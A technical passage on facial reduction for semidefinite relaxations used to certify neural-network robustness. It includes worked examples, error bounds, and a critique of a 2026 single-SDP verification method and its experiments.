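MOSEK does return useful values on fairly deep networks. *Fast SDP certification of neural networks* (Boyer, Rambour and colleagues, 2026) used it to solve layer-based SDPs, with hidden intervals and triangle cuts, for adversarially trained MNIST networks with nine layers of 100 or 200 neurons. With changes of up to 0.026 per pixel, the layer-based relaxation of 2021 certified 41 of the 96 correctly classified images on the narrower network. On the wider one, with changes of up to 0.015, it certified 56 of 100. A new version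 that handles all rival classes in one SDP certified 25 and 71, respectively. These counts depend on the optimal values that MOSEK reported, so they are not independent proofs, but they show that a thin interior need not stop the solver at nine layers. The original 2018 relaxation, which is not split into layers, took an average of 6,717 seconds per image on the narrower network and 48,817 seconds on the wider one. Boyer and colleagues see loose bounds and the size of the programs as the obstacles in deep networks.

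Ueda and colleagues left out first-order methods because these methods use heuristic stopping rules, so apparent convergence cannot establish whether an interior exists. This objection applies only to diagnosis. A method such as SDP-FO searches for good multipliers, and its final eigenvalue check is valid whether or not the relaxation has an interior. Ueda and colleagues also expect a missing interior to affect first-order methods more severely, since they don't use second derivatives, but the study did not test this.

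Ueda and colleagues also decided against trying facial reduction. They object that it does not always reach strict feasibility and that it requires solving further SDPs, which may themselves be numerically unstable. They think it is unlikely to be practical in its general form and suggest a version built for the structure of neural networks as future work.

No replication or published reply seems to have appeared by October 2026. The August 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues does not cite the preprint, although it tests relaxations of increasingly deep networks and states that one of its conclusions requires Slater's condition.

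## Facial reduction: the method and its history

Ueda and colleagues could not determine with high-precision arithmetic whether a relaxation had a very thin interior or none. In exact arithmetic, a feasible SDP without an interior always has a short algebraic proof of that fact, consisting of a single matrix that also determines which directions to remove. Borwein and Wolkowicz built the facial reduction algorithm on this idea in 1981.

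### Faces and exposing matrices

A face of a convex cone is a smaller cone $F$ inside it with a special property: if the sum of two members of the cone lies in $F$, both members lie in $F$. Each face of the positive semidefinite cone consists of the matrices whose range lies in some fixed subspace. If the columns of $V$ form a basis of that subspace, then

$$F=\{VRV^\top: R\succeq0\},$$

where $R$ has one row for each column of $V$. (This $R$ is unrelated to the trace cap in the dual bounds.) When $V$ has fewer columns than rows, every matrix in $F$ is singular, but $R$ itself can still be positive definite. If the feasible set of an SDP lies in such a face, writing $P=VRV^\top$ therefore loses no feasible matrix and may give the problem an interior in terms of $R$.

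For a feasible SDP with constraints $\mathrm{tr}(A_kP)=b_k$ and $P\succeq0$, exactly one of these statements is true:

- Some feasible $P$ is positive definite.
- Some multipliers $y$ give a nonzero matrix $W=\sum_k y_kA_k\succeq0$ with $\sum_k b_ky_k=0$.

Such a $W$ is an exposing matrix. Every feasible $P$ satisfies

$$\mathrm{tr}(WP)=\sum_k y_k\,\mathrm{tr}(A_kP)=\sum_k b_ky_k=0 .$$

A positive definite $P$ would make the left side positive, so the two statements cannot both hold. For positive semidefinite matrices, $\mathrm{tr}(WP)=0$ also implies $WP=0$, so the range of every feasible $P$ lies in the kernel of $W$.

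To prove that one of the statements must hold, suppose that no positive definite matrix satisfies the equations. Then a hyperplane separates the solutions of the equations from the positive definite matrices, so some nonzero $W$ has inner product at most zero with every solution and at least zero with every positive definite matrix. The second property makes $W$ positive semidefinite. A linear function that is bounded above on the solutions of linear equations is constant there, so $W=\sum_k y_kA_k$ for some $y_k$, and the constant is $\sum_k b_ky_k$. This constant is at most zero, and it must equal zero because a feasible $P$ exists and the inner product of two positive semidefinite matrices cannot be negative.

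*A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations* explains that the method changes little when the problem has inequality constraints. The multipliers on the inequalities must have the right sign, and any inequality with a nonzero multiplier holds with equality at every feasible point.

### The algorithm

1. Look for $y$ such that $W=\sum_k y_kA_k$ is nonzero and positive semidefinite and $\sum_k b_ky_k=0$. If there is none, the problem is strictly feasible and the algorithm stops.
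2. Compute a matrix $V$ whose columns form a basis of the kernel of $W$.
3. Substitute $P=VRV^\top$, which turns each $A_k$ into $V^\top A_kV$ and $C$ into $V^\top CV$. Drop any redundant equations.
4. Repeat with the smaller problem.

Each round shrinks the matrix and makes at least one equation redundant. Hu, Sotirov and Wolkowicz (2020) note in *Facial Reduction for Symmetry Reduced Semidefinite and Doubly Nonnegative Programs* that the algorithm therefore needs at most $\min\{m,s-1\}$ rounds for $m$ equations and an $s\times s$ matrix. The algorithm ends at the minimal face, the smallest face that contains the feasible set, and does not change the primal optimal value.

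For a small example, let $P$ be the lifted matrix for $(1,x,z)$, with the constraints

$$P_{11}=1,\qquad P_{22}-2P_{23}+P_{33}=0,\qquad P_{22}=P_{13}-P_{12}.$$

The last two are the lifted forms of $(z-x)^2=0$ and $x^2=z-x$. The matrix of the second constraint is itself an exposing matrix, with eigenvalues 0, 0 and 2:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&-1\\0&-1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad P=VRV^\top=\begin{pmatrix}R_{11}&R_{12}&R_{12}\\R_{12}&R_{22}&R_{22}\\R_{12}&R_{22}&R_{22}\end{pmatrix}.$$

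The first round merged $x$ and $z$ into one variable. The third constraint is now $R_{22}=0$, so the matrix with diagonal $(0,1)$ exposes a smaller face. The second round deletes the second row and column of $R$ and leaves the one-by-one problem $R_{11}=1$, which is strictly feasible. The only feasible $P$ has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

A single round could not have reached this result. The condition $\sum_k b_ky_k=0$ forces the first constraint's multiplier to be zero, so the top left entry of any exposing matrix is zero, and so is the rest of its first row. The third constraint has nonzero entries in that row, so its multiplier must also be zero. The only exposing matrices available in the first round are therefore multiples of $W$.

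### Singularity degree and Sturm's error bound

The singularity degree of an SDP is the smallest number of rounds that facial reduction needs. It is zero exactly when the problem is strictly feasible. The example has degree 2. *Error Bounds and Singularity Degree in Semidefinite Programming* (2019) notes that choosing an exposing matrix of the largest possible rank in each round achieves this minimum.

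In 2000, Sturm showed that this number also limits how far a nearly feasible matrix can be from a feasible one. Let $\mathcal F$ be the feasible set, $\mathcal L$ the set of solutions of the equations, $\mathbb S_+$ the positive semidefinite cone, and $d$ the singularity degree. For any bounded set of matrices $P$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$\mathrm{dist}(P,\mathcal F)\;\le\; c\,\Big(\mathrm{dist}(P,\mathbb S_+)^{2^{-d}}+\mathrm{dist}(P,\mathcal L)^{2^{-d}}\Big).$$

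For $d=0$, the distance is at most proportional to the violation, as it is for linear programs. Each additional round counted in the degree $d$ applies another square root to the violation in the bound. *Amenable cones* (2017) credits Sturm with first linking error bounds to facial reduction.

In the example, the rank-one matrix built from $(1,\,0.01,\,0.0101)$ satisfies the first and third constraints exactly and violates the second by $10^{-8}$. Many solvers would accept an error of this size, but the matrix is about 0.02 away from the only feasible one. After the first round of facial reduction, an error of $10^{-8}$ in $R_{22}=0$ lets $R_{12}$ reach only $10^{-4}$. The second round removes this source of error.

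Sturm's bound cannot be improved in general. *Strict complementarity in semidefinite programming* (2026) describes his example with $n\times n$ matrices and singularity degree $n-1$, in which a violation of $\epsilon$ can occur at a distance of $\epsilon^{1/2^{n-1}}$. For $n=6$, a violation of $10^{-16}$ can occur at a distance of about 0.3. Sturm's theorem does not give a value for $c$, but *Radial-type error bounds for semidefinite feasibility problems without strict feasibility* (2026) supplies explicit constants.

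The degree depends on both the feasible set and how we write the constraints. Every feasible matrix in the example satisfies $P_{12}=P_{13}$. If we add this redundant equation, the constraints combine into an exposing matrix whose lower right block has rows $(2,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. That block is positive definite, so one round is now enough. Hu and Xu (2026), in *Face Structure in Partial Facial Reduction of Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary Programs*, observe the same effect in much larger problems.

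### The difficulty of finding W

The further SDPs that Ueda and colleagues objected to come from the first step of the algorithm. They can be as hard to solve as the original problem and are often just as badly conditioned. Since $WP=0$ for every feasible $P$, no exposing matrix $W$ is positive definite unless the only feasible $P$ is zero, so the SDP for finding $W$ usually lacks an interior too. Hu and Xu point out that regularised versions of this search may still require solving SDPs.

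Rounding errors are particularly dangerous here. Some eigenvalues of a computed $W$ are nearly zero, and someone has to decide which to treat as zero. If the feasible set is thin in some direction but not flat, a solver may return a matrix that looks like an exposing matrix when no true one exists. Removing that direction discards feasible matrices, possibly including some that represent real runs of the network. The minimum can then rise above the true margin and produce a false certificate.

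Known feasible points can narrow the search for an exposing matrix. If $P^\star$ is feasible, every exposing matrix satisfies $WP^\star=0$, so we only need to search within the kernel of $P^\star$. In the example, this reduces the search from three-by-three to two-by-two matrices. *A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations* builds $P^\star$ by averaging the lifted matrices of several known solutions, and reports that the method is on average four times faster than standard facial reduction on its benchmark problems.

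### Partial facial reduction

Permenter and Parrilo (2014), in *Partial facial reduction*, proposed looking for $W$ only among simpler matrices. (The journal version appeared in 2018.) One choice is the diagonally dominant matrices, in which each diagonal entry is at least the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in its row. Each of these is a nonnegative combination of matrices $gg^\top$, where $g$ is a unit coordinate vector $e_i$ or a sum or difference $e_i\pm e_j$, so it is automatically positive semidefinite. The first step of the algorithm becomes a linear program:

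$$\text{find } y \text{ and } \lambda\ge0 \text{ with}\quad \sum_k y_kA_k=\sum_g\lambda_g\,gg^\top,\qquad \sum_k b_ky_k=0,\qquad \sum_g\lambda_g=1 .$$

Any solution gives a valid exposing matrix for the original SDP, but the absence of a solution doesn't prove that the SDP has an interior. The choice of allowed matrices determines which relations the search can find:

| Matrices allowed for $W$ | Problem to solve | Relations it can find |
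|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, nonnegative | Linear program | A variable is always zero |
| Diagonally dominant | Linear program | Also: two variables are always equal or opposite |
| Diagonally dominant after rescaling the variables | Second-order cone program | Also: two variables always have a fixed ratio |
| All positive semidefinite | SDP | Any number of variables |

The constant 1 counts as a variable here, so "$x$ is always 1" is a relation between two variables. In the three-by-three example, the diagonal search stops immediately because $W$ has nonzero off-diagonal entries. The diagonally dominant search completes both rounds.

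The linear program also makes exact checking practical. If the entries of the $A_k$ and $b_k$ are rational, as floating-point numbers are, and the program has a solution, it has a rational one. A verifier can use a fast solver to find which $\lambda_g$ are positive, then solve the remaining linear equations in exact fractions. To check the result, it adds up the matrices and confirms that $\sum_k b_ky_k$ is exactly zero and that no $\lambda_g$ is negative. It does not need to examine eigenvalues, and it can find the kernel by exact elimination. A general SDP may have only irrational solutions, which are much harder to check this way.

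All the restricted searches can miss a relation that involves three or more variables. For $x_1+x_2=1$, the natural exposing matrix is $uu^\top$ with $u=(-1,1,1)$. Its diagonal entries are 1, but the absolute values of the other entries in each row add up to 2, so the matrix is not diagonally dominant, and no rescaling makes it so. For 0/1 variables with $x_1+\dots+x_n=1$, Hu and Xu prove the stronger result that even a search allowing vectors $g$ with up to $n$ nonzero entries finds nothing, because the relation requires $n+1$, one for each variable and one for the constant.

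The result can also depend on the choice of basis, which doesn't happen with full facial reduction. Suppose that after the first round of the example we use the columns $(1,1,1)$ and $(0,2,2)$ for $V$ instead of $(1,0,0)$ and $(0,1,1)$. They span the same subspace, but the exposing matrix for the second round has rows $(1,2)$ and $(2,4)$. This matrix is not diagonally dominant, so the search stops too early.

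A cheaper search may also need many more rounds. Hu and Xu construct a family of relaxations from the equations

$$x_1+x_2=0,\qquad x_2+x_3+x_4=0,\qquad x_4+x_5+x_6=0,\quad\dots$$

for $n$ binary variables, and include each equation only as a lifted square. Full facial reduction uses all the equations at once and finishes in two rounds. The restricted searches for pairs can use only the first equation. Once they have removed $x_1$ and $x_2$, the second equation shrinks to two variables, and so on. They need $n$ rounds, the largest number possible for a matrix of this size. With 100 variables, that is 100 rounds instead of 2. If the relaxation also includes the equations in their plain linear form, which are redundant, even the diagonal search finishes in one round. Adding simple redundant equations first may therefore help more than a stronger search.

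### Using the original problem

Sometimes we can find the empty directions from the nonconvex problem behind an SDP. Suppose that all its solutions $x$ satisfy $Ax=b$, and that every other linear equation they all satisfy follows from this system. Then every lifted vector $(1,x)$ lies in the kernel of the matrix $M=(-b\;\;A)$. Hu, Sotirov and Wolkowicz choose a matrix $V$ whose columns form a basis of this kernel and prove that the reduced relaxation is strictly feasible. They add the lifted matrices of solutions whose lifted vectors span the kernel, which gives a positive definite $R$ after scaling. Their theorem also covers relaxations that require every entry of the matrix to be nonnegative. Products that are zero at every solution are fixed to zero, and all other entries can be strictly positive.

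In *Connectivity via convexity*, Hrga, Siebenhofer and Wiegele (2024) apply the theorem to the problem of splitting a graph into two weakly connected parts. For a graph with $n$ vertices, their relaxation uses a matrix $P$ with $2n+3$ rows and requires $\mathrm{tr}(M^\top MP)=0$, which no positive definite $P$ can satisfy. They give $n+1$ explicit vectors that span the kernel of $M$. For 100 vertices, this reduces the matrix from 203 rows to 101 without any search for $W$.

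In that problem, the trace constraint ensures that every feasible matrix lies in the chosen face. Without such a constraint, a relation that holds for every true solution may fail for some matrices in the relaxation. Hu, Smith and Xu (2026), in *Face Identification via Polyhedral Relaxations for Binary Programs*, give an example with two binary variables that must be equal. Their relaxation requires $P_{12}=P_{13}$ for the variables themselves but not for their products, and it contains

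$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac14\\\tfrac12&\tfrac14&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix is positive definite, so no exposing matrix exists and ordinary facial reduction changes nothing. Yet both true solutions, $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$, lie in the smaller face where $x_1=x_2$. Restricting the relaxation to that face tightens it by removing spurious matrices. If the margin were $0.4-(x_1-x_2)^2$, the original relaxation would give a minimum of $-0.6$, while the restricted one would give the true minimum of $0.4$.

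This kind of restriction is sound for certification because every true solution stays feasible. However, the exposing matrix does not come from the SDP's own constraints, as it ordinarily would, so checking the proof also requires confirming that the relation holds for every true solution.

### Faces from linear programs

The August 2026 paper by Hu, Smith and Xu gives a way to find such relations by linear programming. It introduces a variable for each product of up to $k$ binary variables. For every group of $k$ variables, it requires each product of $k$ factors of the form $x_j$ or $1-x_j$ to be nonnegative. For $k=2$, with $y_{12}$ for the product $x_1x_2$, the inequalities are

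$$y_{12}\ge0,\qquad x_1-y_{12}\ge0,\qquad x_2-y_{12}\ge0,\qquad 1-x_1-x_2+y_{12}\ge0 .$$

The method adds the linear constraints of the SDP and uses linear programs to find every equation that holds throughout the resulting polyhedron. The equations that involve only single variables define the face, which contains all true solutions. This face is never larger than the one found by a search for $W$ that allows vectors $g$ with up to $k$ nonzero entries. For $k\ge3$, that search would itself require an SDP.

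The linear program grows quickly with $k$, with up to $2^k\binom nk$ inequalities, or 156,800 for $n=50$ variables and $k=3$. The method may also stop before the restricted SDP is strictly feasible. The paper proves these comparisons but reports no running times.

The choice of $V$ also affects how much computation is needed to solve the reduced SDP. A basis from a numerical eigenvalue routine usually mixes all the variables, so $V^\top A_kV$ can be dense even if $A_k$ has only a few nonzero entries. For relaxations of binary problems, Hu and Xu show that the restricted searches for pairs avoid this. The final face depends only on which variables are fixed at 0 or 1 and which groups of variables are equal. A relation with any other ratio, such as $x_1=2x_2$, forces both binary variables to be zero, and the next round removes them. $V$ can then consist of zeros and ones, with at most one 1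 in each row, and each entry of $V^\top A_kV$ is a sum of entries of $A_k$. The inputs and outputs of neurons are not binary, so this result does not apply directly to networks.

Another way to preserve the structure is to keep $P$ at full size and add the equations $PU=0$, where the columns of $U$ span the directions to be removed. Hu, Smith and Xu do this between rounds so that each row of $P$ still stands for the same variable, and they prove that further rounds of ordinary facial reduction find the same faces in this form. The full-size $P$ is still singular, so an interior-point solver needs the substitution $P=VRV^\top$ after the last round.

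## Removing directions from a network's relaxation

As of October 2026, no published study seems to have run a general facial reduction algorithm on a network-verification SDP. But verification tools routinely delete neurons before solving, and some of these deletions amount to a round of facial reduction. For those deletions, the exposing matrix follows directly from the constraints, so there is no need to search for it.

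### Inactive neurons and fixed inputs

Suppose bound propagation shows that a neuron's output $z$ has upper bound zero. Its lower bound $l$ may be negative, because some tools use the range of the neuron's input here. Write $P[z^2]$ for the entry of $P$ that stands for $z^2$, and similarly for other products. The interval constraint and the ReLU constraint $P[z]\ge0$ then give

$$P[z^2]\;\le\; l\,P[z]\;\le\;0 .$$

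If $g$ is the vector with a 1 in the position of $z$ and zeros elsewhere, then $\mathrm{tr}(gg^\top P)=P[z^2]$, so the exposing matrix is $W=gg^\top$. To pass to the smaller face, we delete the row and column of $z$ from $P$.

With $z=0$, the ReLU equation for $z$ becomes $0=0$ and can be dropped. But the inequality $z\ge s$, where $s$ is the neuron's input, becomes $s\le0$, which constrains the previous layer. In the first hidden layer, the input intervals already imply this constraint. In deeper layers, a spurious $P$ may violate it. Facial reduction proper keeps the constraint, while a tool that drops it along with the neuron gets a valid but possibly weaker bound.

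A fixed input works much the same way. If an attacker can change only one patch of an image, every pixel outside the patch has an interval $[a,a]$. Since $P[1]=1$, the interval constraint for such a pixel $x_j$ becomes

$$P[x_j^2]-2a\,P[x_j]+a^2P[1]\;\le\;0 .$$

The left side is $\mathrm{tr}(gg^\top P)$, where $g$ has $-a$ in the position of the constant 1 and 1 in the position of $x_j$. This trace cannot be negative, so it is zero, and the row of $x_j$ equals $a$ times the row of the constant. The verifier can therefore replace $x_j$ by $a$ everywhere.

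A neuron that depends only on fixed inputs is constant too, and the same round can remove it. Take $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(wx+b)$ with $x$ fixed at $a$, and suppose that $\sigma=wa+b$ is positive. For any number $\gamma$,

$$(z-\sigma)(z-wx-b)+\gamma(x-a)^2=(z-\sigma)^2-w(z-\sigma)(x-a)+\gamma(x-a)^2 .$$

If $\gamma\ge0$, the ReLU equation, the inequality $z\ge wx+b$ and the interval on $x$ make the left side at most zero after lifting, for every feasible $P$. If $\gamma>w^2/4$, the right side is a positive definite quadratic form in $z-\sigma$ and $x-a$, so it is at least zero after lifting. Both sides must therefore be zero, which forces $x=a$ and $z=\sigma$. A similar identity covers $\sigma\le0$.

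These are the only removable directions in the 2018 relaxation without intervals on hidden layers. If every remaining neuron has a nonzero weight on some quantity that is not fixed, the vector construction from the discussion of deep networks gives a positive definite feasible matrix, so a general algorithm would find no exposing matrix. Adding intervals on hidden layers also makes the directions of neurons with upper bound zero removable, but usually no others.

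### Always-active neurons

A neuron that is on for every allowed input satisfies $z=w^\top x+b$, so it seems just as easy to remove. The verifier replaces the row of $z$ in $P$ with $b$ times the constant's row plus the sum of the rows for $x$, weighted by $w$. This restricts $P$ to the face defined by the kernel of $gg^\top$, where $g=(-b,-w,1)$.

For a fixed input, however, the SDP itself implied the identity. Here it does not. With $s=w^\top x+b$, the ReLU equation says $P[z^2]=P[zs]$, so

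$$P[(z-s)^2]=P[s^2]-2P[zs]+P[z^2]=P[s^2]-P[z^2] .$$

Nothing in the relaxation makes this difference zero. For $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ with $x$ in $[1,3]$, the matrix

$$P=\begin{pmatrix}1&2&2.05\\2&4.5&4.35\\2.05&4.35&4.35\end{pmatrix}$$

for $(1,x,z)$ satisfies the ReLU equation and every inequality strictly, even with the interval $[1,3]$ on $z$ as well. Its leading determinants are 1, 0.5 and 0.01125, so it is positive definite. No exposing matrix exists, and facial reduction would leave this SDP as it is.

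Substituting $x$ for $z$ removes $P$ from the feasible set, because $P[(z-x)^2]=0.15$ and the substitution requires it to be 0. Removing such points can raise the lower bound on the margin. For example, the margin $x+0.1-z$ is always 0.1 in the network, but its minimum in the SDP is $-0.025$, at $x=1.75$ and $z=1.875$. After the substitution, the minimum is 0.1, which certifies the network.

The triangle cut, which forces $P[z]=P[s]$, is enough for this margin but closes only part of the gap. The matrix above satisfies the cut and remains positive definite if we change 2.05 to 2 and 4.35 to 4.25. Facial reduction would remove the slack variables of $z\ge s$ and $z\le s$, but no direction of $P$.

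The substitution counts as facial reduction under the broad definition in *A Primal Approach to Facial Reduction for SDP Relaxations of Combinatorial Optimization* (Hu and Xu, 2026), which allows a reduced problem to lose spurious matrices as long as it keeps the lifted matrix of every true solution. It doesn't count under the standard definition, because it can change the feasible set and the optimal value.

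In binary optimisation the difference often disappears, because the relaxation already contains the lifted equations. In *Exact Convex Reformulations of Binary Quadratic Programs from Facially Reduced Semidefinite Relaxations* (2026), these equations make every feasible matrix singular. Removing the empty directions leaves the bound unchanged, though some remaining constraints may still lack a strictly feasible point. A verifier can create the same situation by first adding $P[(z-s)^2]=0$ for each always-active neuron. These added equations are the only source of tightening, since the facial reduction that follows only shrinks the matrix. Hu and colleagues showed in 2020 that one round of facial reduction is enough if the lifted equations account for every linear relation among the true solutions.

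### Averaging real runs

Real runs of the network give a quick way to show that an interior exists. Take $N$ allowed inputs and let $\xi_k$ be the vector of 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs in run $k$. Each $\xi_k\xi_k^\top$ is feasible, and the feasible set is convex, so the average

$$\bar P=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N\xi_k\xi_k^\top$$

is feasible too. For any vector $g$,

$$g^\top\bar P\,g=\frac1N\sum_{k=1}^N(g^\top\xi_k)^2 ,$$

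which is zero only if the relation $g^\top\xi_k=0$ holds in every run. If 1, the inputs and the neuron outputs are linearly independent functions on the ball, a finite number of runs is enough to break every such relation, and $\bar P$ is positive definite.

In the two-neuron network, with $z_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2)$ and $z_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$ on the square, five runs suffice. The inputs $(0,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$ give

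$$\bar P=\frac15\begin{pmatrix}5&1&2&4&1\\1&3&1&3&1\\2&1&2&3&0\\4&3&3&6&1\\1&1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad\det\bar P=\frac1{3125}.$$

This matrix also satisfies all the inequalities strictly, so the relaxation is strictly feasible and there is nothing to remove.

The converse fails. Every run of an always-active neuron obeys the same linear identity, so every average is singular, yet the relaxation in the last example had a positive definite matrix. Linear relations can also hold between neurons that switch between active and inactive. Bollig's small network for computing $\max(u,v)$ contains both $\mathrm{ReLU}(v)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-v)$, whose difference is always $v$. The 2018 relaxation doesn't enforce this relation either, so it still has an interior unless other constraints remove it. Proving that the SDP has no interior requires an exposing matrix, because a linear relation that holds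 in the network may not hold in the relaxation.

Dependence is more likely when the radius is small and many neurons are stable, meaning always on or always off. As the ball shrinks, it meets fewer of the boundaries where neurons switch, and once it meets none, the network is linear plus a constant on the ball. In the LP-trained MNIST network from 2018, about 100 of the 500 hidden neurons switched on a typical image. The other 400 outputs were zero or linear in the 784 pixels and the constant, so an average of real runs has rank at most 885, while $P$ has 1,285 rows.

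A small perturbation radius also forces every feasible $P$ to be close to singular. The interval constraint on input $x_j$ is $P[(x_j-\bar x_j)^2]\le\varepsilon^2$, so the smallest eigenvalue of any feasible $P$ is at most $\varepsilon^2$. At $\varepsilon=0.001$ this bound is $10^{-6}$, about the size of the constraint violations that Ueda and colleagues saw in MOSEK. Rescaling each input to $[-1,1]$, as SDP-FO does, removes this particular effect. *Affine Facial Reduction for Semidefinite Relaxations of Binary and Mixed-Binary Optimization Problems* (2024) notes more generally that strict feasibility alone does not guarantee numerical stability.

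One could instead use the average to keep only the directions that real runs have reached. Hu and Xu do this for combinatorial problems by restricting the SDP to the range of an averaged matrix, which guarantees an interior without solving another SDP. But their proof that the restriction keeps all true solutions requires the average to have the largest rank that any average of true solutions can have. Suitable solutions are often easy to generate for combinatorial problems with a known structure, but for a network, an average over random inputs may never reach that rank.

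The neuron $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+\dots+x_{20}-19)$, with all inputs in $[-1,1]$, is on only near one corner of the input box, in about $4\times10^{-25}$ of the volume. A million random runs would almost certainly leave its row in $\bar P$ at zero, and restricting to the range of $\bar P$ would then delete the neuron. If the margin is $0.5-z$, the certificate would be false, because the reduced problem gives a minimum of $0.5$ while the true minimum, at the corner, is $-0.5$.

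Sampling is still useful when combined with proven identities. The rank of a sample average is a lower bound on the largest possible rank, and each independent identity that a verifier has proved for the whole ball lowers the upper bound by one. If the two bounds are equal, the verifier has found every linear relation and can safely restrict the problem to the face they define.

### What bound propagation finds

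Verifiers prove stability by computing an interval for each neuron's input $s$. The neuron is always inactive if the upper end is at most zero, and always active if the lower end is at least zero. In the first hidden layer, when the allowed inputs form a maximum-norm ball, interval arithmetic gives the exact range of $s$, apart from rounding, and so finds every stable neuron. In later layers it treats the neurons of the previous layer as if they could all take their extreme values at once.

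For example, suppose we add a third neuron $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1+z_2-2.2)$ to the two-neuron network. It is always off, since $z_1+z_2$ never exceeds 2. Interval arithmetic bounds each of the two outputs by 2, so its upper bound on the new neuron's input is 1.8. The triangle relaxation lowers this to 0.8, and α-CROWN cannot do better with the same intervals because it also bounds each ReLU separately. The 2018 SDP gives 0.214, which is still positive. With all pairwise products added, the SDP's bound on $z_1+z_2$ is 2.162, which is below 2.2 and so proves that the neuron is inactive.

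Ueda and colleagues point out that a complete method such as mixed-integer programming could find every inactive neuron, but that this would be almost the same as solving the original verification problem.

### One SDP for all classes

Boyer and colleagues went furthest in removing stable neurons. Their single SDP for all rival classes introduces a variable $\beta_j$ for each rival $j$, equal to 1 for the class that the attack targets and 0 for the others, and minimises

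$$f_{i^\star}-\sum_j\beta_jf_j\qquad\text{with}\quad\sum_j\beta_j=1,\quad\beta_j\in\{0,1\},$$

where $f_j$ is the score of class $j$ and $i^\star$ is the correct class. Before relaxation, the minimum is the smallest margin against any rival, so a positive lower bound certifies the image against all of them. A class drops out in advance if the intervals show that some other rival always scores at least as high.

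The relaxation splits $P$ by layers and adds the $\beta_j$ to the last block. It requires $P[\beta_j^2]=P[\beta_j]$ and sets the products of different $\beta_j$ to zero. These constraints create a direction that facial reduction can remove:

$$P\Big[\big(\textstyle\sum_j\beta_j-1\big)^2\Big]=\sum_jP[\beta_j^2]+\sum_{i\ne j}P[\beta_i\beta_j]-2\sum_jP[\beta_j]+1=1+0-2+1=0 .$$

The last block is therefore singular for every network and image. Replacing one $\beta_j$ with 1 minus the sum of the others removes the direction without changing the bound, but the published program keeps every $\beta_j$. Restricted searches tend to miss relations like this one, which involves 100 quantities for a network with 100 classes.

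Solving a single SDP saves time but does not by itself tighten the bound. Given a feasible matrix for one rival whose scores all lie inside their computed intervals, setting $\beta_j=1$ for the highest-scoring rival gives a feasible point of the combined problem with the same or a smaller margin. Any tightening must therefore come from the extra constraints that the saved time allows, or from the treatment of stable neurons.

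Boyer and colleagues delete inactive neurons and substitute always-active ones in every layer except the last hidden one. In a program split by layers, the substitution has a cost. Suppose that $a=p^\top x+q$ is an always-active neuron, $y$ contains the other neurons in its layer, and $z=\mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top y+ra+b)$ is in the next layer. The ReLU equation becomes

$$z^2-w^\top yz-(b+rq)\,z=r\sum_ip_i\,x_iz .$$

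The products $x_iz$ link layers that are two apart, and no block contains them. With $l_i\le x_i\le u_i$ and $0\le z\le h$, Boyer and colleagues replace them with linear bounds known as McCormick inequalities:

$$\max\{l_iz,\;u_iz+hx_i-hu_i\}\;\le\;x_iz\;\le\;\min\{u_iz,\;l_iz+hx_i-hl_i\}.$$

The ReLU equation becomes a few inequalities. Each product can be off by as much as $(u_i-l_i)h/4$, which shrinks as the intervals narrow. Choosing a bound separately for each product would allow exponentially many combinations, and the program includes only four of them. The substitution tightens the relaxation by enforcing the neuron's identity and loosens it by losing the exact products, and either effect can be larger.

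The paper swaps the lower and upper bounds. For $x_i=0.5$ in $[0,1]$ and $z=1$ in $[0,2]$, the printed bounds require $x_i z$ to be at least 1, although it is 0.5. One of the printed inequalities for the products with $\beta_j$ is also invalid, because it forces a neuron's output to zero whenever $\beta_j=0$. These look like misprints, but the certificates are sound only if the public code uses the correct forms.

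The experiments compare the new SDP with the 2021 layer-based relaxation, the 2022 version with 10% of the product cuts, and the original 2018 SDP. In the table, 9×100 and 9×200 are the nine-layer MNIST networks mentioned earlier. Each cell shows how many correctly classified images the method certified and the average time per image over all classes.

| Network and radius | New SDP | 2022 SDP | 2021 SDP | 2018 SDP |
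|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 9×100, 0.026 | 25 of 96; 5,896 s | 41 of 96; 3,699 s | 41 of 96; 559 s | 6,717 s (30 images) |
| MNIST, 9×200, 0.015 | 71 of 100; 5,054 s | 56 of 100; 12,184 s | 56 of 100; 906 s | 48,817 s (30 images) |
| CIFAR-100, 0.001 | 121 of 139; 2,091 s | 92,776 s (one image) | 72,136 s (one image) | solver failed |

On the narrower MNIST network, the new method certified 16 fewer images than the 2021 relaxation and took more than ten times as long, even though it used all the product cuts. On the wider network, it used 60% of the cuts and certified 15 more images, but took over five times as long. Using 10% of the cuts in the 2022 version added no certified images on either network, so the gain on the wider network may come from using more cuts. The experiment changed the cuts, the class variables and the pruning together, so it cannot separate their effects.

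Using a single SDP saves a lot of time on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The older methods need up to 99 SDPs per image, and on the one image tested they took 34 to 44 times as long as the new method's average. The new method certified 121 of 139 images, but those 139 were the only ones of the 1,000 test images that the network classified correctly. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the allowed change of 0.001 is also only about a quarter of one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image.

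Boyer and colleagues also combined three datasets of characters and clothing into one with 67 classes and trained networks on 5, 20, 50 and 67 of those classes. As the number of classes grew, the running time of the 2022 method rose steeply, while the new method's stayed roughly level. They write elsewhere that the 2021 method's running time grows exponentially with the number of classes, but that method solves one SDP per rival class, so its time should grow only linearly.

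They also tested the substitution of always-active neurons separately on the narrower MNIST network, using ten random images for the new SDP. The substitution cut the 2022 method's running time by more than half throughout. It cut the 2021 method's time by more than 40% when the ratio of always-active to switching neurons was above 2, and the new SDP's by more than 60% when the ratio was above 1.5. The loss in the optimal value also shrank as the share of stable neurons grew. The new SDP lost the most certificates from pruning, which may partly explain its poor result on this network. Boyer and colleagues expect tighter intervals to reduce the loss.

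They suggest using the pruned SDP inside a branch-and-bound verifier, but have not built one. Each split fixes a neuron as on or off and may make others stable too, so the SDPs would get smaller as the search goes deeper.

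## Whether a reduced problem still certifies the network

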